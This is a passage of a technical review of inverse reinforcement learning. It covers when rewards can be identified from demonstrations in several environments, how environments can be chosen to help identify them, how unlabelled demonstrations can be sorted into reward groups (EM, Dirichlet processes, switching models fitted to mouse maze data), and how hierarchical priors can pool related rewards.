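Even when the rank condition holds, noisy data can make the reward hard to identify. Suppose the exit from X jams one time in ten instead of being fully blocked. The rank is still 3, so perfect data would identify the reward. But under the two candidate rewards, the agent stays in X with probability 0.50 and 0.52. A researcher would need about 3,000 visits to X before that gap reached two standard errors, compared with about 20 if the exit were fully blocked.

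Cao and colleagues therefore advise checking how sensitive the equations' solution is to small errors. Errors in the dynamics matter too, since a tiny change in an estimated probability can alter the rank. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin. If each estimated transition table is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, and the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds $\epsilon\sqrt{2k}\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$, then the true matrix also passes the test. (That singular value measures how close the equations are to leaving a second degree of freedom.)

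*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, measures the difference between environments as an angle. The reward changes that demonstrations in an environment cannot reveal form a subspace. The subspaces of any two environments share the direction that adds a constant to the reward, so the first angle between them is always zero. The second angle measures how close they come to sharing another direction. The larger it is, the better a reward learned from both environments transfers to a new one. In the two-state example, the second angle is about 19 degrees when the exit is blocked and 1.4 degrees when the exit jams one time in ten.

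### Parts of the reward that stay hidden

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state. For example, a driver may hate rain but cannot affect the weather, so adding any amount to the reward for rainy days leaves the driver's behaviour unchanged in every city.

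For most purposes this doesn't matter, since the hidden part affects behaviour only if the agent gains control over the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask for less than full recovery. They ask when every reward that fits the observed demonstrators will also produce the best policy in a particular new environment. They prove that this happens exactly when watching a demonstrator in the new environment would rule out no further rewards. In terms of the equations, adding the new environment must raise the rank by exactly $n$, just enough to determine its $n$ new values.

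The researchers tested this in a gridworld where wind pushes the agent around. Adding demonstrators under different wind patterns narrowed down the reward until there were four demonstrators, and adding more had no further effect. The reward was still not fully identified, but a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a new wind pattern. The researchers conjecture that the number four is linked to the number of wind directions.

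Their second test used a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Two demonstrators gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward, but the condition for transfer still held for a third environment with much more volatile productivity. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment) identified it exactly.

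### Choosing where to watch

A researcher who can design environments can choose ones that help identify the reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied an experimenter who watches one agent in a series of environments. The agent always takes the best action, and its reward depends only on the state. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so Amin and Singh treated rewards that differ only in these ways as equivalent. They tried to remove all other ambiguity about the reward.

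If the experimenter can choose any dynamics at all, their algorithm has two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states by knockout. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state of the pair. Its choices show which state in each pair it prefers, so each environment halves the number of candidates.
2. Place every other state on the scale between them. In each state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter adjusts $\alpha$ by binary search until the agent is nearly indifferent, which gives the state's reward as a mix of the two extremes.

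Each environment tests all the states at once, so the number of environments needed for $d$ states and an error of $\epsilon$ grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$. For 100 states and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 20 environments are enough.

Few experimenters can choose environments freely. For a restricted set of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that tracks all the rewards that fit the observations so far and picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest share of them, however the agent responds. The rule needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy.

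They tested the greedy rule on simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the best result they found had an error above 5 on its worst square. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule had reduced this error to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. Only the greedy rule's error was small enough to distinguish the squares worth 1 from those worth nothing. They approximated the rule by considering only ten random mazes in each round.

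Later work has kept the idea but changed the rule for choosing environments. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) looks for environments in which any single policy would do badly on average across the rewards that still seem plausible, because the demonstrator's behaviour there is the most informative. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) illustrates why the choice matters with two gridworlds that have the same features but different layouts. Feedback in one identifies a reward that works in both, while feedback in the other leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the learner choose the dynamics in which it observes the demonstrator, and builds its test environments with chosen angles between them.

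### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

Tasks can also differ in their explicit rewards. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) split the reward into two parts. The first, $\theta_\star$, is the person's own reward, such as one for courtesy towards pedestrians, and is unknown to the learner. The second, $R_t$, is the known reward for task $t$, such as one for parking successfully. The person acts to maximise $\theta_\star + R_t$. The dynamics may also change between tasks, but the learner always knows them.

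If the learner can choose the tasks, it can measure the unknown reward by varying the known one. Amin and colleagues fix the reward of one reference state at zero. In every other state, the person can either stay forever or go to the reference state. If the person stays in state $s$, then $\theta_\star(s) + R_t(s)$ is at least zero, and if the person leaves, it is at most zero. The learner adjusts $R_t(s)$ by binary search in all the states at once. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are. Because the known reward has fixed units, the learner also recovers the scale of $\theta_\star$, which the 2016 method could not recover.

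The harder case is a learner that must take tasks as they come, possibly from an adversary. For each task:

1. The learner receives the dynamics and the task reward $R_t$.
2. It proposes the policy that would be best if the person's reward were $c_t$, its current estimate.
3. If the policy's value falls short of the best possible by more than $\epsilon$, judged by the person's true reward, this counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the right behaviour.
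4. After a mistake, the learner updates its estimate.

The update works by elimination. Let $\eta$ list how much time the learner's policy spends in each state, with later steps discounted, and let $\eta^\star$ do the same for the person's policy. The person's behaviour is better by more than $\epsilon$ under the true reward, but no better under the learner's estimate:

$$(\theta_\star + R_t)\cdot(\eta^\star - \eta) > \epsilon, \qquad (c_t + R_t)\cdot(\eta^\star - \eta) \le 0.$$

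Subtracting the second from the first removes the task reward and leaves $(\theta_\star - c_t)\cdot(\eta^\star - \eta) > \epsilon$. The true reward therefore lies on one side of a plane through the estimate. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards centred on its estimate. It discards the half on the wrong side of the plane, finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains the other half, and moves its estimate to the new centre.

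Every mistake shrinks the ellipsoid by at least a fixed factor, and candidates very close to the true reward are never ruled out, so the mistakes must eventually stop. Amin and colleagues prove that the learner makes at most $2d(d+1)\log(4\sqrt{d}/\epsilon)$ mistakes, where $d$ is the number of unknown reward weights and $\epsilon$ is the error tolerance. This limit holds for any sequence of tasks, however long, but it is loose. With ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1, it allows about 1,065 mistakes. In the worst case, any algorithm makes at least a number of mistakes proportional to $d\log(1/\epsilon)$, because an adversary can test one weight at a time and set the task reward so that the learner has an even chance of being wrong.

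The learner may never discover $\theta_\star$, even if the number of mistakes it can make is limited. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing more about the person. This is harmless until the task changes, and the learner then gets new information from its next mistake.

The basic guarantee assumes that the person reveals a whole policy. Amin and colleagues also give a version in which the person shows only single trajectories. These start from the state where the learner went wrong, because a trajectory from the usual starting point might never reach it. Single trajectories are noisy, so the learner collects a batch of mistakes before each update, and the limit on the number of mistakes grows by a factor of roughly $1/\epsilon^2$.

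### Different rewards under the same dynamics

All of these results depend on a shared unknown reward. Demonstrations of different unknown rewards under the same dynamics do not by themselves remove the ambiguity. Two taxi drivers in the same city, with separate preferences and the same discount factor, give two sets of equations that share no unknown reward. Each driver's reward keeps its own shaping ambiguity, and records from other drivers with their own preferences do not reduce it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the same ambiguity arises with continuous states and actions.

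Adding known task rewards does not remove this limit if the dynamics stay the same. The two rewards in the two-state example still lead to the same behaviour when any known bonus is added to both, because they still differ only by a shaping term. Repeated IRL can recover $\theta_\star$ in one suitable environment because it assumes that the reward depends only on the state, which rules out most shaping terms.

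Narrowing down separate rewards therefore requires either demonstrations of each reward in several environments or an assumption about the rewards themselves. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that a single reward has a simple structure, such as low rank. With many rewards, one can instead assume a relationship between them, for example that each person adds an unknown preference to a common goal. Data from other people then help only as far as that assumption is true.

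## Sorting unlabelled demonstrations into groups with separate rewards

The simplest way to relate the rewards is to assume that there are only a few, each shared exactly by many demonstrations. A city with thousands of drivers, for example, would have only a handful of driving styles. If the analyst knew which demonstrations belonged to which style, each group would be an ordinary single-reward problem. Without labels, the problem is circular because estimating either the groups or the rewards requires knowing the other.

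*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) sorts unlabelled demonstrations using expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for data with missing labels. EM starts from a guess at the rewards, sorts the demonstrations, refits the rewards and repeats. One of the paper's examples is a train station, where some people are catching trains and others are meeting passengers. Recordings of such a crowd are easy to collect, but they don't come with labels for each person's purpose.

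### Alternating between sorting and fitting

The analyst first chooses a number of groups, $K$. Each group $j$ has reward weights $\theta_j$ and a share $\rho_j$, the proportion of demonstrations expected to come from it. The algorithm sets both at random and then repeats three steps:

1. For each demonstration $\tau_i$ and each group $j$, compute the probability that the demonstration belongs to the group:

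$$z_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j \prod_{(s,a)\in\tau_i} \pi_{\theta_j}(a \mid s)}{\sum_{l} \rho_l \prod_{(s,a)\in\tau_i} \pi_{\theta_l}(a \mid s)}.$$

2. Set each share $\rho_j$ to the average of $z_{ij}$ over all demonstrations.
3. Run IRL once for each group, counting demonstration $i$ with weight $z_{ij}$, to get new reward weights $\theta_j$.

Suppose reward A makes a driver go left at each junction with probability 0.9, and reward B with probability 0.1. A driver goes left, left, right. This path has probability $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.081$ under A and $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.009$ under B. If both rewards were equally likely beforehand, the path belongs to A with probability $0.081/0.090 = 0.9$. If only 20% of drivers follow A, the probability falls to 0.69.

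Each left turn multiplies the odds that the path belongs to A by nine and each right turn divides them by nine, so a long path can usually be sorted with little doubt. Sorting is much harder when the rewards are similar. If the two probabilities of going left were 0.6 and 0.4, a typical A driver would make 12 left turns and 8 right turns at 20 junctions, and the path would belong to A with probability 0.84.

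Four paths, LLL, LLR, LRR and RRR, illustrate the fitting step. Under the original rewards, they belong to A with probabilities 0.999, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.001. When each turn is weighted by its path's probability of belonging to A, left turns make up 82% of the total weight. If the junctions are all alike and a turn has no later consequences, the new reward for A makes drivers go left with probability 0.82, and the new reward for B makes them go left with probability 0.18. After a few more rounds, these probabilities settle at 0.79 and 0.21.

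The result depends on the rewards the groups start with. If both start with the same reward, the first step splits every path evenly between them and the third step gives both the same new reward, so the groups never separate.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used a maximum likelihood method close to maximum entropy IRL for the fitting step, but any IRL method can take its place. For a new demonstrator, the formula in the first step gives the probability that the demonstration belongs to each group. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy with the highest expected value is optimal for the average of the group rewards, weighted by these probabilities. However, very consistent demonstrators produce rewards on a larger scale, which gives their group more weight in the average than its probability alone would.

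Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tested the sorting on a 5-by-5 grid with puddles between the start and the goal. One simulated expert avoided the puddles and the other ignored them. The dataset held 12 demonstrations, five from the first expert and seven from the second, and the researchers set $K$ to 5. After ten rounds, EM had produced two distinct policies and three copies, and had sorted the clear cases correctly. Some paths could have come from either expert, and EM divided these between groups.

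Their second test used a driving simulator with three lanes, oncoming cars and a verge on each side. A person imitated four drivers: one who avoided both collisions and the verge, a "student" who avoided collisions but didn't mind the verge, and two who hit every car, only one of whom stayed on the road. The researchers ran EM with six groups and then gave it a new demonstration by the student. The resulting policy earned more of the student's reward than either a policy learned from the new demonstration alone or one learned from all the demonstrations merged.

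*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes an earlier project that used EM grouping to sort students into types by their behaviour in a teaching system, which it represented with 17 discrete features. Its method, like most of this kind, could not handle large continuous state spaces. *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi et al., 2020) addresses a different restriction, where the analyst has only recorded data and no model of the environment.

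### Letting the data set the number of groups

An analyst is unlikely to know in advance how many different rewards a set of demonstrations reflects. Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), removed the need to fix the number of groups, $K$, by using a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of groups. Under this prior, a demonstration's probability of joining an existing group is proportional to the group's size, and its probability of starting a new group is proportional to a constant $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ and existing groups of six and three demonstrations, the next demonstration has prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 of joining those groups and 0.1 of starting a new one.

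Choi and Kim combined this prior with Bayesian IRL. Their algorithm draws samples from the posterior distribution over groupings and rewards by making random proposals:

1. For each demonstration, propose a group using the probabilities above. If the group is new, draw its reward from the prior over rewards.
2. Accept the move if the proposed reward makes the demonstration more probable than its current one does. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods.
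3. For each group, propose a small change to the reward, partly random and partly in the direction that raises its posterior probability, and accept or reject it by a similar rule.

The analyst still influences the number of groups through $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the expected number of groups among 100 demonstrations under the prior is about five, and larger values of $\alpha$ increase it. Clear evidence in the demonstrations can override this expectation, which it cannot do with a fixed $K$. A new demonstrator can also have a reward that fits none of the existing groups.

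Choi and Kim compared their method with EM, and with running Bayesian IRL separately on every demonstration. In one test, three simulated drivers on a three-lane road each gave three demonstrations of 40 steps. The first liked to drive fast in the left lane and the second fast in the right lane, while the third drove more slowly and tried to hit other cars. The results are averages over ten datasets:

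| Method | Value lost on the original demonstrations | Groups found | Value lost on new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fit for each demonstration | 0.52 | – | 0.41 |
| EM, at most 3 groups | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| EM, at most 6 groups | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior on rewards | 0.35 | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior on rewards | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

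EM did worst when Choi and Kim gave it the correct number of groups. It often put two different drivers in one group and then had no spare group to separate them. Even with six groups, it did worse than no grouping. Choi and Kim attribute this to local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves, although a better one exists.

The same problem appeared in the video game *Mario Bros*, with three demonstrations from each of four types of player: an expert, a coin collector, an enemy killer and a player who avoided both coins and enemies. EM failed to match the groups to the players even after 100 restarts. The Dirichlet process method put one of the coin collector's games in the expert's group and split the enemy killer's games between two groups, but otherwise separated the players. The rewards also made sense. For example, the coin collector's group had a positive weight for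 coins and a negative weight for killing enemies.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) reports a reimplementation that sorted demonstrations from two reward types perfectly on a 10-by-10 grid, scoring 1 on an index of agreement with the true groups. Maximum entropy IRL scored 0, as expected, since it fits one reward to all the demonstrations and does no sorting.

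### Maximum entropy IRL for two ways of sorting onions

Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, extended maximum entropy IRL to allow a flexible number of groups. On a visit to a farm's processing line, they saw workers switch between two techniques for removing blemished onions as they worked. The workers either picked up an onion and inspected it closely or rolled their hands over many onions at once, which was faster but less accurate.

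Running maximum entropy IRL inside the EM loop requires solving a full problem for every group in every round. Arora and colleagues instead wrote a single optimisation problem that applies the usual maximum entropy objective to each group and also makes the *group shares* as uneven as possible by minimising their entropy. Two equal groups have an entropy of 0.69, a 90:10 split has 0.33 and a single group has 0, so the second aim favours few groups.

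The method was tested with a simulated robot arm. The demonstrator was another simulated arm with two known rewards, one for each technique, built from the same eight features. These included whether a blemished onion was in the bin and whether an action inspected several onions at once. With 64 demonstrations, the value lost was already very low, and at every dataset size it was lower than with Choi and Kim's method or EM. Most runs produced two groups, but a few merged the two techniques into one.

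Arora and colleagues then had the arm sort onions using the learned rewards. With the careful technique, the demonstrator put 4 of 12 blemished onions in the bin and no good ones. The new method caught 3, Choi and Kim's method caught 2, and EM caught 3 but also threw away a good onion. With the rolling technique, the demonstrator caught 8, the new method 6 and the other two 5 each. The new method again did best overall, but the methods differed by only an onion or two. EM sorted about as well as Choi and Kim's method, even though it had lost much more value than the other two methods. When using the learned careful technique, the arm also sometimes picked up and put down the same onion repeatedly, which the counts don't include. This happened because the learned reward gave the wrong weight to the feature meant to prevent it.

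### Rewards that switch within one demonstration

The methods so far assume that each demonstration has one reward throughout. This assumption fails when a worker changes technique halfway through a recording. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Michini and How (2012) proposed sorting individual observations instead of whole demonstrations, so that several simple rewards could replace one complicated reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, Nguyen and co-authors (2015) give the example of a driver who takes the highway to lunch but changes route when an electronic toll comes into effect.

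As with the commuter whose habits depend on the time of day, one reward could explain this driver if the state recorded whether the toll was in force. Switching models are useful when nobody can measure the missing part of the state, such as an animal's thirst.

Much recent work tests such models on the same mice. Rosenberg and co-authors (2021) let mice run freely in the dark for seven hours in a branching maze with 127 positions. Ten mice were short of water and could drink at a port at the end of one branch, at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten had no shortage of water and no port. At each position, a mouse could go left, go right, turn back or stay.

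Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), assumed that a mouse's motives change gradually. Their model, dynamic IRL, describes the reward at time $t$ as a blend of a few fixed maps of the maze:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s).$$

Each map $u_k$ assigns a reward to every position, and the weights $\alpha_{k,t}$ drift slowly over time. The algorithm alternates between fitting the maps and fitting the weights. All the mice in a group share the same weights at each moment of a trip, so their trips must follow a similar course. Ashwood and colleagues therefore first used a clustering algorithm to select similar trips, which left 200 from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others.

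After being fitted to 80% of the trips, the model predicted the mice's moves in the rest much better than two maximum entropy methods with a fixed reward. Two maps were enough for each group of mice. For the thirsty mice, one map rewarded the water port and the other rewarded the entrance, which became more attractive than the port after about six seconds. For the other mice, an "explore" map that rewarded many places replaced the water map.

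*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) assumes instead that an animal's motives change abruptly. At each step, the animal follows one of $K$ rewards, and the probability of switching depends only on which reward it is following now. The fitting again uses a form of EM, which computes the probability of each reward at every time step, using the steps before and after, and then refits each reward to the steps that probably belong to it.

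This model predicted held-out moves better than dynamic IRL for both groups of mice on the selected trips from the same maze. Zhu and colleagues used two rewards for each group, a number they chose with the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts a penalty for extra parameters from the quality of the fit. They named the rewards "thirsty" and "tired" for the first group and "exploring" and "tired" for the second.

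Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step function describes changes of motive better than a smooth curve. Their comparison with dynamic IRL doesn't isolate the effect of that choice, because the two methods also define rewards and solve the underlying IRL problem differently. Their rewards depend on both the action and the position, while those of dynamic IRL depend only on the position. In a simulated grid where the agent switched abruptly, their method already outperformed dynamic IRL when both models had only one reward.

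They also applied their method to nine mice choosing between two water spouts, only one of which worked at a time. Once a mouse had learned which one worked, the experimenters swapped them. A model with three rewards divided the behaviour into three kinds of period, in which the mice chose correctly 86%, 64% and 56% of the time. In one of the two less accurate kinds, the mice chose at random after an error, and in the other they tended to switch sides whatever had happened before. Models with two and three rewards did about equally well on the penalised fit, and the researchers chose three because the result made more biological sense.

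### Adding the animal's recent history

Both models were fitted to short, similar trips of about 20 steps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the thirsty mice's full records, cut into 238 stretches of 500 steps. It made two changes to the switching model. The probability of switching depends on where the mouse is, since a mouse that has just drunk is likely to want something else. The reward can depend on the previous position as well as the current one, since the port gives no second drink to a mouse that stays there.

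They first tested this on 200 simulated demonstrations in a 5-by-5 grid with known rewards. Only the full model, with both changes, recovered the rewards accurately. It also best predicted the real mice's held-out moves, and it found three rewards, for water, home and exploration. In the exploration mode, the normalised reward it inferred for a mouse already at the port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, which fits the 90-second rule.

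Including history in the reward didn't help in every dataset. Ke and colleagues also studied mice wandering in an empty arena, using 159 sequences of 300 movements such as sniffing, grooming and running. Making the reward depend on the previous movement lowered the held-out score, but making the switching depend on the current movement still improved it. The researchers suspect that the way they prepared the data caused the lower score, because they had merged repeated movements and removed rare ones, so the time between consecutive entries could vary widely.

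*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) presents the latest model for the maze. The model replaces the fixed window of past positions with a recurrent neural network that keeps a running summary of everything the mouse has done so far. With three rewards, its held-out log-likelihood was −0.65 per move, compared with −0.73 for the model of Ke and colleagues and −0.87 for a single reward. These scores correspond to geometric-average probabilities of about 52%, 48% and 42% for the mouse's actual move, compared with 25% for a random guess.

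The lead over Ke and colleagues may be partly an artefact. In the maze experiment, the network's input at each step includes the mouse's move at that step, and its output sets the weight of each reward. A score that uses these weights is therefore based on predictions that already depend on the move being predicted.

### No true reward for a mouse

Predicting held-out moves tests the policy, so it can't distinguish between rewards that produce the same policy. In a fixed maze, two rewards that differ by a shaping term predict the same moves and therefore get the same score on any number of held-out trips. Dynamic IRL removes much of this ambiguity by assuming that rewards depend only on position, but this works only if the assumption is true of mice. Switching makes the problem worse because, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* points out, the ambiguity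 can arise anew at every time step when the reward changes over time.

Unlike simulated demonstrators, the mice have no known reward to compare with the inferred one. The water port is only part of what they seek, since the second group explored without one. Researchers therefore judge the maps by whether they look sensible, such as whether a mode they call "water" ends at the port. This check has some value because Ke and colleagues didn't tell their algorithm where the port was. But a map can look sensible and still give wrong predictions if someone closes a corridor, and all these records come from a single maze.

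Some researchers use a substitute when the true reward is unknown. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) compares its reward maps with reference maps from an earlier study and with maps made by hand. The hand-made home map, for example, peaks at the entrance, and the exploration map gives every position the same low reward of 0.3. A high correlation shows that the method agrees with the researchers' expectations, which is weaker evidence than agreement with what the mouse wants.

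A measurement from the animal's brain is more independent. In the empty arena, Ke and colleagues had recordings of dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in signalling reward. Its correlation with the inferred reward was 0.48 and 0.40 in two of the five modes, but 0.27, 0.18 and 0.04 in the others. This supports some of the inferred rewards, though not strongly.

### How many demonstrations sorting saves

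Sorting the demonstrations corrects the error caused by merging them, but once the groups are settled, the algorithm still learns each reward only from that group's data. If a reward takes 50 demonstrations to learn from scratch, as in Gleave and Habryka's gridworld, three equal groups need 150 in total, the same as with labelled data. A group that supplies a tenth of the demonstrations reaches 50 only when the dataset contains 500. Uncertainty about which group a demonstration belongs to raises these numbers further.

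Choi and Kim tested their method and EM in an 8-by-8 grid with three rewards, varying the number of demonstrations per reward from 2 to 12. With few demonstrations, neither method did much better than fitting every demonstration separately, because there was too little data to sort them correctly. The benefit of sorting appeared only as the dataset grew.

Splitting the data can make one of the rewards worse. Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent that heads for a goal but sometimes gives up and returns to the start after hitting obstacles. They measured error as the difference between the learned policy's values and the true ones. Their two-reward model had an error of 5.60 on the reward for giving up, compared with 6.74 for a single reward fitted to all the data. The single reward did slightly better on the reward for reaching the goal (2.06 against 2.40), although this difference is within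 the variation between runs.

Sorting saves demonstrations when many people share exactly the same reward. Suppose 100 drivers each record five trips and fall into four equal groups. Fitting each driver separately leaves five trips per reward, while sorting gives each reward 125. The groups also reduce the number of demonstrations needed from a new driver. Three turns are far too few to learn a reward, but in the earlier example they were enough to choose between A and B with 90% confidence. This works only if the new driver's reward is one of those already found.

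*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) partly shares data between groups. Its reward network has a common base, trained on all the demonstrations, that turns the state into features. Each group has its own smaller network that turns these features into a reward, and the number of groups can grow as in a Dirichlet process. Data from every group help the base learn which features might matter to a demonstrator, but each group's network must still learn how much weight to give them from that group's own demonstrations.

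### When there are no clear groups

The mouse studies show that the data may do little to determine the number of groups. Ashwood and colleagues used two maps, Zhu and colleagues two rewards and Ke and colleagues three. Sheng and colleagues tried up to six rewards, and the held-out score was still rising at six. They chose three because the gains were getting smaller and because the maze has only two obvious attractions, with exploration as a third motive. On recordings of people controlling a robot arm, the score improved from −1.81 with two rewards to −0.82 with six, without levelling off. They reported four because the segments became too short to interpret with five or more.

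Sorting demonstrations into too few groups brings back the errors caused by merging different behaviours. Extra groups leave less data for each one and can separate people who want the same thing. For example, an expert and a novice with identical preferences have rewards on different scales in the maximum entropy model, so a sorting algorithm with enough demonstrations will put them in separate groups. Zhu and colleagues report that when rewards can switch within a demonstration, Dirichlet process models also tend to create redundant groups and jump rapidly between them.

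Local optima are a more practical problem, which analysts can reduce in several ways. They can restart EM from many random points and keep the most likely result, although 100 restarts were not enough in *Mario Bros*. They can allow more groups than they expect to need, which helped a great deal on Choi and Kim's simulated road. They can also group the demonstrations by their feature counts and start EM from those groups, which works best when the behaviours are clearly different.

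None of this helps if the demonstrators don't fall into distinct groups. Suppose drivers' log-odds for going left are spread evenly between −3 and 3. Two groups centred on −1.5 and 1.5 would predict that every driver goes left either 18% or 82% of the time, but a driver in the middle goes left 50% of the time. With $K$ equal groups, the largest error in the log-odds is $3/K$, so keeping it below 0.5 takes more than six groups, each with less than a sixth of the data. A Dirichlet process doesn't avoid this trade-off, because the number of groups keeps rising as longer records of each driver reveal finer differences.

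In such a population, sorting may put drivers at −0.1 and 0.1 in different groups and share no information between them, even though they want almost the same thing. It may also put drivers at 0.1 and 2.9 in the same group and pool all their information. Methods that let the rewards vary continuously can share more between similar drivers than between different ones. Researchers compared the two approaches directly in 2026.

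## Keeping related rewards close to their average: a gridworld experiment

When drivers' preferences vary continuously, an analyst can treat each driver's reward as a draw from one common distribution. The estimated reward for a driver with few recorded trips then stays close to the typical one, while the estimate for a driver with many trips depends mostly on their own trips. The common distribution is unknown in advance, so the algorithm has to infer it from the same demonstrations.

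### A prior learned from all the tasks

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) builds this idea into a three-level model. The top level is a hyperprior, a probability distribution over the priors the population might have. The middle level is the population's actual prior. At the bottom level, each task draws its own reward and policy from that prior, and the policy produces the task's demonstrations.

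Inference works backwards from the demonstrations to estimate both what the tasks share and how much they share. If nine drivers avoid tolls to about the same degree, narrow priors centred on that degree of dislike become more probable, so the estimate for a tenth driver with a single trip stays close to the other nine. If the nine differ widely, broad priors become more probable and the single trip has more influence on the tenth driver's estimate.

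The simplest algorithm in the paper repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prior from the hyperprior.
2. For each task, draw a reward from that prior, and a number for how consistent the demonstrator is.
3. Work out how a demonstrator with that reward and consistency would act, and compute the probability of the task's demonstrations.
4. Multiply these probabilities across all the tasks to get a weight for the whole draw.

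The estimate for each task is the weighted average of the rewards drawn for it. This takes a lot of computation because step 3 solves a planning problem for every task in every draw, and step 4 gives a high weight only to draws that suit all the tasks at once. If one draw in ten fits a given task well enough, only about one in ten billion fits ten tasks together. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also used samplers that make small changes to a current guess, which waste fewer draws but still have to plan for each new reward.

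In a second version of the model, the analyst specifies how close to optimal the demonstrators are likely to be, instead of a formula for their mistakes. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proved a limit on this version's sampling error when the list of candidate rewards is finite. With a discount factor of 0.95 and 10,000 sampled policies, the expected error in a state's value is at most 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 20. But the algorithm must evaluate every sampled policy under every candidate reward, so 1,000 rewards would require ten million evaluations.

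They tested the first version on small random problems, with one 50-step demonstration per task. With 20 tasks, its policies lost less value than their earlier model's, which assumes that all the demonstrations share one reward. Adding tasks improved the new model and slowly worsened the old one. However, they generated the rewards from a hierarchical model like the one their method assumes, so these results do not show how well the method works when that assumption is false.

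In 2018 Gleave and Habryka judged the inference intractable even for moderately sized problems with finitely many states. Bayesian IRL for a single task now takes much less computation. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how to sample $Q$ values and compute the reward from them, which avoids solving a planning problem at every step. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) replaced sampling with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior by gradient descent. Their method learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels. Both methods use a prior supplied by the analyst rather than one learned from other tasks.

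### A penalty on distance from the mean

Gleave and Habryka replaced the hyperprior with one fixed assumption, that the reward weights for most tasks lie close to the mean across tasks. Their method needs demonstrations with task labels. For each task $i$, it looks for the weights $\theta_i$ that maximise

$$\sum_j \log p_{\theta_i}\big(\tau_i^{(j)}\big) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta_i - \bar\theta \rVert^2.$$

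The first term is the log-likelihood of the task's own demonstrations, as in ordinary maximum entropy IRL. The second is a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the task's weights and the mean weights $\bar\theta$, and the analyst chooses its strength $\lambda$. The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign, which would favour weights far from the mean, but the gradient below it has the correct sign.

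The penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on $\bar\theta$ with variance $1/\lambda$, because it equals the logarithm of that distribution apart from a constant. A larger $\lambda$ therefore means a narrower prior. Maximising the sum finds the most probable set of weights under that prior. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives the same interpretation of weight decay, a common penalty that keeps a network's weights close to zero. Gleave and Habryka's penalty instead keeps a task's weights close to those of the other tasks.

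The algorithm makes a small change to maximum entropy IRL. In each round, it averages the tasks' current weights to get $\bar\theta$ and adds $-\lambda(\theta_i - \bar\theta)$ to each task's gradient. Changing one task's weights also moves the mean, but the effects of this shift on all the penalties cancel, so each step can treat the mean as fixed.

### How much weight a few demonstrations get

Near its peak, a log-likelihood is roughly an upside-down parabola, and its curvature measures how strongly the data favour the best-fitting value. For example, one choice at a fork with even odds adds a curvature of 0.25 to the log-likelihood of the driver's log-odds. If each demonstration adds this much, the penalised estimate from $n$ demonstrations is

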